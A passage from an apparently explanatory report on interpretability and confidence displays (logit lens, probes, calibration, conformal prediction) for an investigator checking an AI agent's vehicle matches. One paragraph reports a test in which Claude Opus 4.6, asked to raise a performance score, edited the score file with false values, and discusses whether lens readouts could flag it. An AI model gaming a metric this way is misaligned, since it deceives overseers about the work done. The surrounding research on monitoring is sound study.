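With a matcher that takes two seconds per comparison, the 100 runs would take just over three minutes. If the panel had to repeat the agent's whole ten-minute analysis each time, the runs would take nearly 17 hours, and she would do better to compare the plates first.

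## What do a model's layer-by-layer activations tell an expert?

Testing edited photographs takes many extra runs, but a model has already computed its activations by the time it answers. At every layer, the model holds a vector for each token, called the token's *hidden state*. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open vision-language model, turns an image into 576 tokens and has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. That makes about 75 million numbers for one photograph, far too many for the investigator to read.

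Researchers condense a model's activations in several ways. The logit lens turns a hidden state into words, sparse features turn it into a list of concepts, and a probe turns it into a single score, such as the chance that the answer is wrong. Relevance propagation works back through the layers from the answer to the image and produces a heatmap.

### Turning a hidden state into words

A language model ends by giving every word (or part of a word) in its vocabulary a score. It multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix *W* that has one row per word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The *logit lens* applies this last step early, to the hidden state *h* of a middle layer:

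softmax(*W* norm(*h*)),

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its last step. Leaving the rescaling aside, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the vocabulary has three words, with rows (1, 1) for "truck", (1, 0) for "car" and (0, 1) for "road". The scores are 3, 2 and 1, which softmax turns into 67%, 24% and 9%.

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to image patches, giving each patch its own list of likely words. In a panel, the investigator could point at the driver's door and read "truck", "door" and "white". *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) uses a grid instead, with the patches of a bus along one axis and the layers along the other. Each cell contains a word, and brighter cells mark higher confidence.

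The words are often less helpful than in these examples. In late layers, patches can decode as commas or small words such as "a" and "in". *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) attributes this to a bias from the text side of the model. After the researchers removed the bias, the patches decoded as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". The words an expert sees can therefore depend on a correction she doesn't know about.

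*LatentLens* (2026) identifies another problem with the logit lens, which gives words that could plausibly come next, even if they don't describe the patch. For one patch it gave "potato", presumably because the patch showed a couch and the phrase "couch potato" is common. LatentLens instead displays pieces of text whose hidden states resemble the patch's. For a patch of a church tower, it found "large tower with clocks". This is much easier to read, but the similarity between hidden states doesn't show that the model used the tower in its answer.

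### Words that the model could say

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the last layer. This is roughly true late in a model but not earlier. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference with a method they call the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, they measure how a small change in a hidden state changes the final states at that position and later ones, and they average the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix *J* for each layer, and the formula becomes

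softmax(*W* norm(*J h*)).

A word ranks high if the hidden state generally makes the model more likely to output it, now or later, but the word may never appear in this answer.

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, the researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens at middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When they replaced the "spider" part of the hidden state with an "ant" part and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. This is good evidence that the model used what the lens showed.

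They also split the model's representation of each concept into a part that a few lens words could express and a remainder. The expressible part held only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5%.

Other processing bypasses this part. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. If a model compares two trucks in a similarly automatic way, the lens might never show the word "logo" even though the match depended on the logo.

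An expert would also have trouble interpreting the lens's output. The lens covers only concepts with single-token names, and it lists them without showing how they relate. If the panel displayed "logo", "door" and "different", the investigator couldn't tell whether the logos or the doors differed. Gurnee and colleagues found some readouts they could not interpret, and the first third of the layers gave mostly noise. Most of their examples involve text, so the results are weaker evidence about comparing photographs.

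Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a test similar to an agent doing analysis, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens while it typed the false values. That would be a useful warning, but an expert could also have found the fault in a record of the agent's file changes. The lens would add more when that record looks normal, though even then Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring these words is enough to catch misbehaviour.

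### When the evidence is present but the answer is wrong

If a model says that a red traffic light is green, its hidden states may never have contained the colour red, or they may have contained it without the model using it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, built a method called VELens to distinguish the two:

1. Take the image patches inside a box around the traffic light.
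2. At each layer, use the logit lens to rank the vocabulary for every patch.
3. Compute the share of rival colours that rank below "red". If "red" beats nine of ten rivals, the patch scores 0.9.
4. Combine the patches into one score per layer, and train a small classifier on these scores to decide whether evidence for "red" is present.

Another classifier checks whether the model has located the object. Veikherman and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with questions about colour, material and shape on about 6,000 images. They detected evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

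The classifiers can make mistakes, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound on the share of errors that occurred although the evidence was present. They added noise to the object in each image and counted how often the classifiers then detected no evidence. For LLaVA, their results imply a rate of about 69.3%. They assume that the classifiers would detect nothing at least this often if the evidence were truly missing. The classifiers detected nothing in only 15.6% of LLaVA's errors, so the evidence was missing in at most 0.156 / 0.693 = 22.5% of them and present in at least 77.5%. The lower bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

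When Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the object, they corrected 25.2% of the errors where evidence had been detected and 12% of the others. The detection method therefore finds something relevant, but most of the errors remained.

In an activation display, patches that decode as "dent" on both doors don't show that the model compared the dents correctly, just as an attention map that highlights the right spot doesn't. A disagreement between the activations and the agent's report would be more useful to the investigator. If the agent reports a white truck but "blue" ranks above every other colour in the truck's patches, a panel could flag the conflict, and she could settle it by looking at the photograph. Veikherman and colleagues did not test VELens as a warning for users, and their method requires a box around the object, which a detector would have to supply.

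### Sparse features and relevance propagation

A hidden state mixes many concepts together, and a single number in it may respond to several unrelated ones. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is a small network that converts a hidden state *h* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *h* from the list:

*f* = max(0, *E h* + *b*) and *ĥ* = *D f*.

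Training adjusts *E*, *b* and *D* to make |*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …) small. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once.

A panel might list "company logo, 4.1", "dented metal, 2.3" and "street at night, 0.4", with sample photographs beside each label. Training produces no labels, so a person or a language model has to look at the inputs that activate each feature most and name it. A feature labelled "dented metal" might also respond to rust or reflections. Anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is missing from the list.

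Gurnee and colleagues note that training the features is expensive. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, remark that sparse autoencoders work poorly on vision-language models because of instability and inconsistencies between images and text, though they did not test this. Instability would be a serious fault in a panel, because if a second training run gave a different list of concepts for the same photograph, the investigator could not tell which list to believe.

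*Relevance propagation* starts from the score for the answer and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the image. In its basic form, each unit passes its relevance *R* back in proportion to what it received:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

where *z*ᵢⱼ is the amount that unit *i* contributed to unit *j*. Suppose "same truck" has a score of 10, of which unit A supplied 6 and unit B supplied 4. Unit A received 3 from the logo and 1 from the number plate, so it passes back 4.5 and 1.5. Unit B received 1 each from the logo and the road, so it passes back 2 to each. The heatmap gives the logo 6.5, the road 2 and the plate 1.5, which add up to the original 10.

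The relevance scores can add up correctly and still be divided wrongly. If a unit receives 5 from one source and −4.9 from another, the total is only 0.1, and the formula assigns them 50 and −49 times the unit's relevance. Practical versions change the rule to avoid such extremes, and attention layers need their own rules because they multiply parts of the input by each other. Different rules can give different heatmaps for the same answer, and a deletion test can compare those heatmaps. AnswerMap's developers used such a test to compare relevance propagation with attention and occlusion.

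Researchers can also test whether activations matter by changing them, as Wang and colleagues do with *activation patching*. They run a model on an original picture and on an edited one, for example with a red object turned green. They then copy activations from the original run into the edited run, one layer at a time, and measure how far the score for the original answer recovers. A large recovery shows that the relevant information passes through that layer. This could help an engineer find where a vehicle comparison goes wrong, but an investigator with a queue of matches would gain little from a chart of layers.

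### Training a probe to recognise wrong answers

To build a probe that predicts correctness, researchers ask a model many questions with known answers and save its hidden state each time. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, and test the result on new questions. A panel could display *p* as a number, or show a warning whenever *p* falls below some threshold.

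The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Wang and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed for the wrong reasons. If most of the false matches in the training set came from night-time photographs, the probe might learn to detect darkness. It would then miss false matches in daytime photographs and raise needless warnings about night-time ones.

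### The VLM Reliability Probe

Mann and colleagues (May 2026) used three open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, to compare probes with other signs that an answer is correct. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, June 2026) reports largely the same experiments, so the two preprints count as one study.

They first tested whether the shape of the attention map predicted correctness. On 3,090 pooled questions, correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of separate bright regions and −0.012 with the spread of attention. The models still relied on the patches they attended to most, since masking them lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. In about 15% of the LLaVA failures they examined, attention was sharply focused on the right object. In about 22% of correct cases it was scattered, mostly because the question concerned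 the whole scene.

The probes did much better on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The table compares the probes with output confidence, the probability the model gave its own answer. VQA v2 contains general questions about photographs, and TextVQA contains questions about text that appears in them. All figures are AUROC.

| Model | POPE: confidence | POPE: probe | VQA v2: confidence | VQA v2: probe | TextVQA: confidence | TextVQA: probe |
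|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.541 | 0.956 | 0.559 | 0.745 | 0.563 | 0.721 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.554 | 0.738 | 0.892 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.532 | 0.971 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.852 |

On POPE, the probes for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, while confidence was barely better than guessing. On VQA v2, confidence beat the probe for two of the three models. POPE's questions are all of one kind, so a probe may learn to recognize a regular mistake that does not occur elsewhere. The truck match is a different task, so a score of 0.97 on POPE is weak evidence of how well a probe would work for it.

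#### Watching an answer form

Mann and colleagues also used the logit lens to track the *truth margin*, the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any other answer. In LLaVA, the margin was flat for roughly the first half of the layers and reached its maximum in the last one. In PaliGemma, it peaked at layer 14 of 18. At the point where the models best integrated the image, between 48% and 82% of the margin's growth came from the parts of the layers that process each token separately, rather than from attention. This helps explain why attention maps contain so little information about correctness.

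In one example, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. The model answered "No", although the dog was wearing one and attention was tightly focused on the dog. The logit lens showed support for "Yes" rising over the first ten layers and then falling by layer 14. This shows the error clearly, but the model gave "No" a probability of only 54.6%, so a plain confidence display would also have suggested caution.

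For a new question, a panel could show the gap between the two leading answers at each layer, but not the truth margin, because calculating that requires the right answer. The investigator might see "different" lead for many layers before "same" overtakes it, but she would still need evidence that matches with this pattern are wrong more often than other matches.

#### Removing the neurons that the probe reads

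A probe can find a signal that the model doesn't use. To test whether LLaVA used the signal their probe found, Mann and colleagues switched off the five neurons in the model's last layer that counted most in the probe. On 200 questions, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 52.5%, or four fewer correct answers. Accuracy on object identification fell from 100% to 91.7%, equivalent to one wrong answer in twelve. Switching off five random neurons did not change accuracy.

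Removing the ten strongest probe neurons lowered accuracy by 0.7 points in PaliGemma and not at all in Qwen2-VL. Both models also kept nearly all their accuracy when the researchers switched off about half of a layer at random. The models may store the same information in many places, so these small losses don't prove that the information goes unused. The losses do show that a neuron's importance to a probe is a poor guide to its importance to the model. A panel should not present the neurons behind a warning as the reason for the answer.

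#### Errors in the reported results

The June version also gives probe scores for LLaVA-Bench, a set of 90 open-ended questions. For all three models, these scores match the POPE scores to three decimal places, which is probably a copying error. PaliGemma's LLaVA-Bench score is 0.834 in the May version and 0.738 in the June version.

PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL also have the same confidence score on VQA v2, 0.892. PaliGemma's score is the same in both versions, so Qwen2-VL's is more doubtful. If Qwen2-VL's score is wrong, confidence may have beaten the probe for only one model on that benchmark.

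The LLaVA results also contain contradictions. Mann and colleagues recommend its last layer as a starting point for probes, but they report an AUROC of only 0.620 for a simple probe there, compared with 0.956 for their best probe. According to a figure caption in the May version, switching off single neurons lowered accuracy by 30.1% on average, but the text and tables show almost no effect. The general finding that hidden states contain information about errors is plausible, but a designer should not rely on the exact numbers until someone has repeated the experiments.

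### A warning or the activations themselves?

Mann and colleagues recommend using probes instead of attention heatmaps to judge whether to trust an answer, if the probe reaches an AUROC of at least 0.90 on held-out questions. Below that, they recommend self-consistency, which measures how often repeated samples give the same answer. No probe in the table reaches 0.90 on VQA v2 or TextVQA.

A probe that does qualify could still help or harm the investigator, depending on how she responds to it. In the earlier invented example, she caught 8 of the agent's 20 errors in 100 pairs without a panel. Suppose a probe flags 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. If she checks the 23 flagged pairs thoroughly and accepts the rest, she catches 15 errors. But if the probe flags only 6 of the errors on a new set of photographs and she does the same, she catches at most 6, fewer than the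 8 she caught without a panel, because she no longer checks the pairs it doesn't flag.

Warnings are also less useful when errors are rare. With the same detection rates and only 10 false matches among 1,000, the probe would raise about 107 warnings, and only 7 or 8 would be justified. She would probably start to ignore the warnings.

The panel's developers therefore need to test the warning on pairs like hers whose correct answers are known, including enough night-time photographs and trucks from the same fleet. They should fix the threshold before the test and show her the result in counts, such as "on 500 test pairs, this warning caught 70 of 100 errors and flagged 40 of 400 correct answers".

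A display of the activations would give an expert more detail and could suggest what to check, as in the case of the truck that the agent called white. But a grid of half-formed words is harder to interpret than a heatmap, and the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were still misled by a biased model even when a heatmap showed it highlighting bones instead of lungs. A detailed display can also persuade an expert that she is seeing the model's reasoning. Anthropic describes the words in the Jacobian lens as what Claude is thinking, and an expert who accepts that description may trust a readout more than the experiments justify.

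For most experts, a tested warning is a better choice for the main panel than the full activations, which suit engineers who have to find out why a warning keeps appearing. An expert could still benefit from seeing a specific conflict between the activations and the answer, if the panel describes it in terms they can check in the photograph. Mann and colleagues and Veikherman and colleagues ran their experiments without human participants, so they provide no evidence about whether warnings or activation displays help people make better decisions.

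### Access to the weights

Like attention maps, all of these methods need access to the model's internals, which ordinary commercial APIs do not provide. Anthropic has published code for the Jacobian lens and a demonstration on open-weight models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

A provider could run a probe on its own servers and return the warning with each answer, without releasing the weights. This would work for a panel if customers could also test the warning on their own labelled cases. Otherwise the investigator would have to rely on a test that used someone else's photographs.

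A probe works only on the model it was trained on, because the numbers in another model's hidden states mean different things. If engineers replace the model behind the agent, they have to train and test the probe again. They also have to attach it to the right component, because a probe on the language model that wrote the message might detect only whether the sentence resembles earlier wrong ones. A probe or relevance propagation could work on a specialised vehicle matcher, but the logit lens could not if the matcher outputs a similarity score and has no vocabulary.

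## When can an expert rely on a displayed confidence?

The investigator's agent reported the truck match with 92% confidence. She can rely on that figure, however it was produced, if about 92% of all the answers given that confidence were right.

### Calibration and ranking

*Calibration* is the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. An agent that states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers but gets only 75 right is poorly calibrated, because it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

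An agent that uses many levels of confidence has a gap at each level. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, combine the gaps into an *expected calibration error*. They sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |*conf*ₘ − *acc*ₘ|,

where *n*ₘ of the *N* answers fall into bin *m*, *conf*ₘ is their average confidence and *acc*ₘ is the share that are right. If the same agent also gives 100 answers a confidence of 60% and gets 60 right, its error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 0 = 7.5 points. That looks mild, but all of the error comes from the answers at 90%, which the investigator is least likely to check.

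Good calibration does not ensure that she can tell right answers from wrong ones. Here are two invented agents that each get 80 of 100 answers right:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 80 right answers | 80% | 60% |
| Confidence in the 20 wrong answers | 80% | 50% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 points | 42 points |
| AUROC (ties count as half) | 0.5 | 1 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but it shows the same confidence for every answer, so the expert can't tell which 20 to check. Agent B is poorly calibrated, but it shows 60% for every correct answer and 50% for every wrong one, so she would catch every error by checking the answers marked 50%. With enough labelled cases, a developer could correct agent B by displaying 100% instead of 60% and 0% instead of 50%, but relabelling can't help agent A because its correct and wrong answers have the same number.

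She needs good ranking to decide which match to check first, and good calibration to decide whether a check is worth her time. By the earlier inequality, a check is worth up to *p* × *q* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong. If matches shown at "90%" are right only 75% of the time, then *p* is 0.25 instead of 0.10, and this upper limit is two and a half times what she would calculate from the displayed confidence.

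### The probabilities of the model's words

Some APIs return a model's probabilities for its next word. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 1. If a model gives "same" a probability of 0.54 and "different" 0.06, rescaling gives 90% and 10%. For short-answer questions, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

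The confidence scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini on trivia. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were overconfident, while GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident. All three are old models, and the questions contained no images.

These probabilities may not match the share of answers that are right. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, point out that the chance that a model generates an output differs from the chance that the output is correct. A model that is sure the truck is the same one may divide its probability among "the same truck", "the same vehicle" and "a match", so each phrase looks doubtful.

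An agent that reasons in writing can have the opposite problem. After it has written three sentences arguing that the trucks match, it is almost certain to answer "same". A probability of 0.99 for that word then means that the answer fits those sentences, which may be wrong.

### Confidence that the model states

A panel can also prompt the model to state its confidence, which works with any API. A preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found that commercial models were overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks, where an expert most needs a warning, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

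*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer therefore receives a penalty of 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better.

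Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and gives its actual chance of being correct as its confidence. Two models beat the human tester, though one person's score is weak evidence of how well people in general would do. A designer cannot infer good calibration from a model's accuracy or release date, and has to test the model in use.

Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which stated confidence was less accurate than confidence read from token probabilities. But if the provider returns only text, a panel's developers may have to use stated confidence.

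### Asking the same question again

If the agent outputs "same truck" in 18 of 20 runs, its self-consistency is 90%. With only 20 runs, the long-run share could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Even the exact share would measure how consistently the agent gives that answer, not whether the answer is correct.

Simple counting also fails when the same answer is worded in different ways. Suppose the panel queries the agent ten times for the company name on the door. The agent replies "Harlow Freight" four times, "Harlow Freight Ltd" three times, "the Harlow freight company" twice and "Marlow Freight" once. An exact comparison treats these as four different answers, and the most common one gets only 40%.

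*Semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. In a simple version, if a share *p* of the samples falls into each group, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

Semantic entropy is 0 when every sample means the same thing and rises as the samples spread over more meanings. The ten replies have an entropy of 1.85 bits when each distinct string is counted separately, but only 0.47 bits when they are grouped by meaning into sets of nine and one. A language model usually does the grouping, so the result depends on that model. If it treats "Harlow" and "Marlow" as spellings of one name, the entropy falls to 0 and the panel no longer shows the disagreement that mattered.

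Both measures assume that a model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. If the agent misreads a blurred 8 as a B every time, the samples agree and the panel shows high confidence in a wrong plate. The runs also need some randomness. At a sampling temperature of zero, a model nearly always chooses its most likely next word, so repeating the run adds almost no information.

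Rerunning an agent's whole analysis for each of the twenty samples is as slow as rerunning it to test each edited photograph. The panel could rerun only the last step, but any error in an earlier step would then appear in all twenty samples.

### Conformal prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer and its confidence with a set of possible answers. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, explain how to build sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose the agent must say which of a company's forty trucks appears in a photograph, and its developers want the set to include the right truck 90% of the time:

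1. Collect 99 photographs in which they already know the truck.
2. Give each photograph a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right truck.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 0.85.
4. For a new photograph, include every truck whose score is at most 0.85, meaning that the model gives it a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives four trucks probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. If it gives one truck 0.97, the set contains only that truck. A larger set signals more uncertainty.

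The guarantee assumes that the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99. The score of its correct truck is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model's probabilities need not be calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

A displayed confidence is reliable only if the new cases and the old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. An investigator who moves from daytime traffic cameras to night-time phone pictures breaks this assumption.

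Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average. If 80% of the photographs are from daytime and their sets contain the right truck 95% of the time, the night-time sets could contain it only 70% of the time and the overall rate would still be 90%. Errors can also be concentrated in the answers that look most certain. If the question is "same truck or different trucks?" and the panel returns both answers for 50 of 100 pairs, those 50 sets cannot be wrong. All ten permitted errors could then fall among the other 50 pairs, so a single answer with a "90% guarantee" might be right only 80% of the time.

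A prediction set also gives the expert less information to calculate with than a calibrated probability does. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a decision maker to use a set is not well defined. A set of two trucks doesn't show whether they are equally likely or one is much more likely, so the investigator cannot work out how useful it would be to check either one.

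### Unfamiliar photographs

Much of the evidence on displayed confidence comes from text questions, and *ConfidenceBench* left multimodal models to future work. In the older vision-language models that Mann and colleagues tested, the usefulness of output confidence varied widely between benchmarks. Consistent answers across repeated runs can also mislead, because a model can be consistent without responding to the picture, as GPT-5-mini often was in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Developers who put a 2026 multimodal model behind a panel should therefore test its confidence on the kind of images the expert uses before relying on it.

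In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested an image classifier that chooses among 1,000 labels. Its first choice was right for 82.5% of ordinary photographs. To test unfamiliar pictures, they then added severe blur, snow or frost, using the five kinds of damage that lowered its accuracy most.

The damaged images broke the assumption behind the conformal guarantee, but coverage stayed good because the sets grew much larger. Larger sets are a sensible response to uncertainty, but very large ones are of little use to an expert. Even among 25,000 undamaged images, 1,179 received sets of more than 60 labels. Sets are also not guaranteed to grow enough under other kinds of damage, particularly when a model assigns high confidence to a wrong label.

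### Ten steps at 95%

An agent may find the photographs, read the plates, correct the camera clocks, compare the vehicles and draw a route. Suppose its analysis has ten steps, each right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the chance that the whole analysis is right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

When a panel shows 95% confidence for each of ten steps, the result looks much more reliable than it is. If every step must be right and errors are independent, the result has only about a 60% chance of being right. To reach 90%, the agent would need to get each step right about 99% of the time.

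The product can also underestimate how often the conclusion is right, because some steps may not affect it and the agent may correct a mistake before it finishes. The errors may also be correlated. Up to 95% of the analyses could be free of errors if the errors always occur in the same ones, because a few bad photographs upset every step, but only 50% would be if errors never coincide. The ten figures alone are compatible with any rate in between, so developers have to measure how often whole analyses are right.

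Correlated errors matter more when the panel uses agreement between agents as a check. Worring and colleagues list a verifier agent among the remedies for hallucination. Suppose three such agents check every match, and each misses 20% of the false ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of false matches (0.2³). If they run on the same model and fail on the same photographs, all three could miss up to 20%. Their agreement can therefore mean very little unless the developers have measured how often all three are wrong together.

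Every measure described so far can miss an error in the data a tool returns. Suppose the traffic-camera database gives its times in the wrong time zone. The agent reads them correctly, repeats its calculation 20 times with the same result, and places the truck at the scene an hour late. Its token probabilities are high and its semantic entropy is 0. Each step may have been correct given its input, but these figures don't measure whether the camera data are correct.

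Only information from outside that database, such as a station clock in one of the photographs, could reveal the error. A panel should therefore show "confidence in the calculation" separately from any assessment of the data. Splitting the task into visible steps, as Worring and colleagues propose, also lets the investigator start with the step with the lowest confidence or one that depends on a source she has reason to doubt.

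### A track record on similar cases

Worring and colleagues want the screen to show both the system's performance and its confidence in a result. "92% confident" is a claim about the current match, while "right on 460 of the last 500 matches" describes the system's record on other matches. The performance figure has the advantage of being based on checked answers, but it is the same for an easy match and a hard one.

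In *Calibrating Trustworthiness*, Coscia, Duwal and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that benchmark averages are better for comparing models than for inspecting one response. They showed learning engineers, who build educational software, quality measures for individual responses. With these measures, the engineers agreed more often about which response was better. Greater agreement is useful to a team, but people who see the same misleading score will also agree more.

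For the investigator, the hardest part of using a track record is deciding which past cases count as similar. The agent may have a long record on vehicles in general, a shorter one on vehicles at night, and almost none on trucks from the same fleet at night. A narrower category gives a more relevant but less certain figure. If 46 of 50 night-time matches were right, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 81% to 98%. With 460 of 500, it runs from about 89% to 94%. The panel should therefore show counts for both the broad and the narrow category.

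The proportion of true pairs matters just as much. Suppose developers test the vehicle matcher on a set of pairs, half of which show the same truck twice. It detects 92% of the true pairs and wrongly matches 8% of the false ones, so 92% of the matches it reports are right. The investigator's collection has about eight million pairs. If 4,000 of them are true, the matcher would report 3,680 true matches and about 640,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its reported matches would be right. Even if it wrongly matched only one false pair in 10,000, about 18% of its reported matches would be false.

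A useful track record therefore has to meet several conditions:

- It counts matches that the agent *reported* during searches like this one, because a balanced test set gives a different rate.
- Somebody established the right answers independently. If an examiner accepted a match because the agent proposed it, that match is not evidence of the agent's accuracy.
- The examiner chose the matches at random. A record built from matches that looked suspicious would be too harsh, and one built from matches that held up in court would be too kind.
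- It belongs to the current version of the agent, including its models, tools and data sources.

Such a record omits the true matches that the agent never reported. Developers could estimate how many the agent misses by adding photographs of known vehicles to the collection and counting how many it finds.

There is little evidence that an overall accuracy figure is enough to guide people. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing its answer and 48.8% after an explanation. If the test questions were typical, participants would have done much better by always accepting the AI's answer.

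The explanation stage raised participants' confidence without improving their accuracy. Those who had been more confident in their own answer were less likely to adopt a conflicting recommendation. The study appears to have had only about 27 participants, based on the reported statistics, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

### Confidence scores and people's decisions

A well-calibrated confidence score can influence when people follow an AI but fail to improve their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 72 crowd workers to judge from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Working alone, the workers were right 65% of the time, and the AI was right 75% of the time. After making their own prediction,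 they could switch to the AI's. Half of them saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people, and the researchers had checked this figure for calibration.

Workers who saw the confidence score switched to the AI more often when its confidence was above 80%. Without the score, they switched at about the same rate whatever the AI's confidence. Designers would want this effect, but showing the score did not significantly improve final accuracy.

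The likely reason is that the AI's difficult cases were also difficult for the workers, who were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. They could see from a low score that the AI's answer was doubtful, but they had no better answer to replace it with. A low score is more useful to an investigator who can compare two number plates herself. If the agent is right on 60% of low-scoring matches and she is right on 95% of them after opening the photographs, she can use the scores to choose which matches to check.

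Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also tested explanations, which were bars showing how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. Workers who saw these bars did not adjust their reliance to the AI's confidence, and their accuracy did not improve. But each group in this comparison had only nine people, far too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

### Doubt expressed in words

The words that accompany an answer strongly affect whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The neutral "I would answer it's" also got 68%, so an agent that writes a plain sentence with no expression of doubt may still seem fairly sure. The figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences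 between phrases mean little.

Kim and colleagues tested expressions of uncertainty with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI, which was right on four of the questions. Some of them saw answers that expressed no doubt. For the rest, half the answers began with an expression of uncertainty, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but…").

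| Group | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 72.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% |

The improvement was statistically significant when the AI expressed doubt in the first person, but not when it did so impersonally. People without the AI did best, partly because 93% of them searched the internet and the AI was often wrong.

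Kim and colleagues added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They still made people more cautious. People who saw doubt expressed in the first person did better than those who saw no doubt when the AI was wrong, and no worse when it was right.

The choice of which answers to mark as doubtful still matters. In the first-person group, accuracy on the AI's wrong answers was 52.0% with doubt and 43.6% without, a gain of 8.4 points. On its right answers, accuracy was 89.2% with doubt and 92.2% without, a loss of 3.0 points. By these figures, expressing doubt improves accuracy on balance only when the chance of an error is above about 26%. The estimates are exploratory and have wide margins, but they illustrate why an agent that hedges every answer would reduce accuracy once its error rate fell below that threshold.

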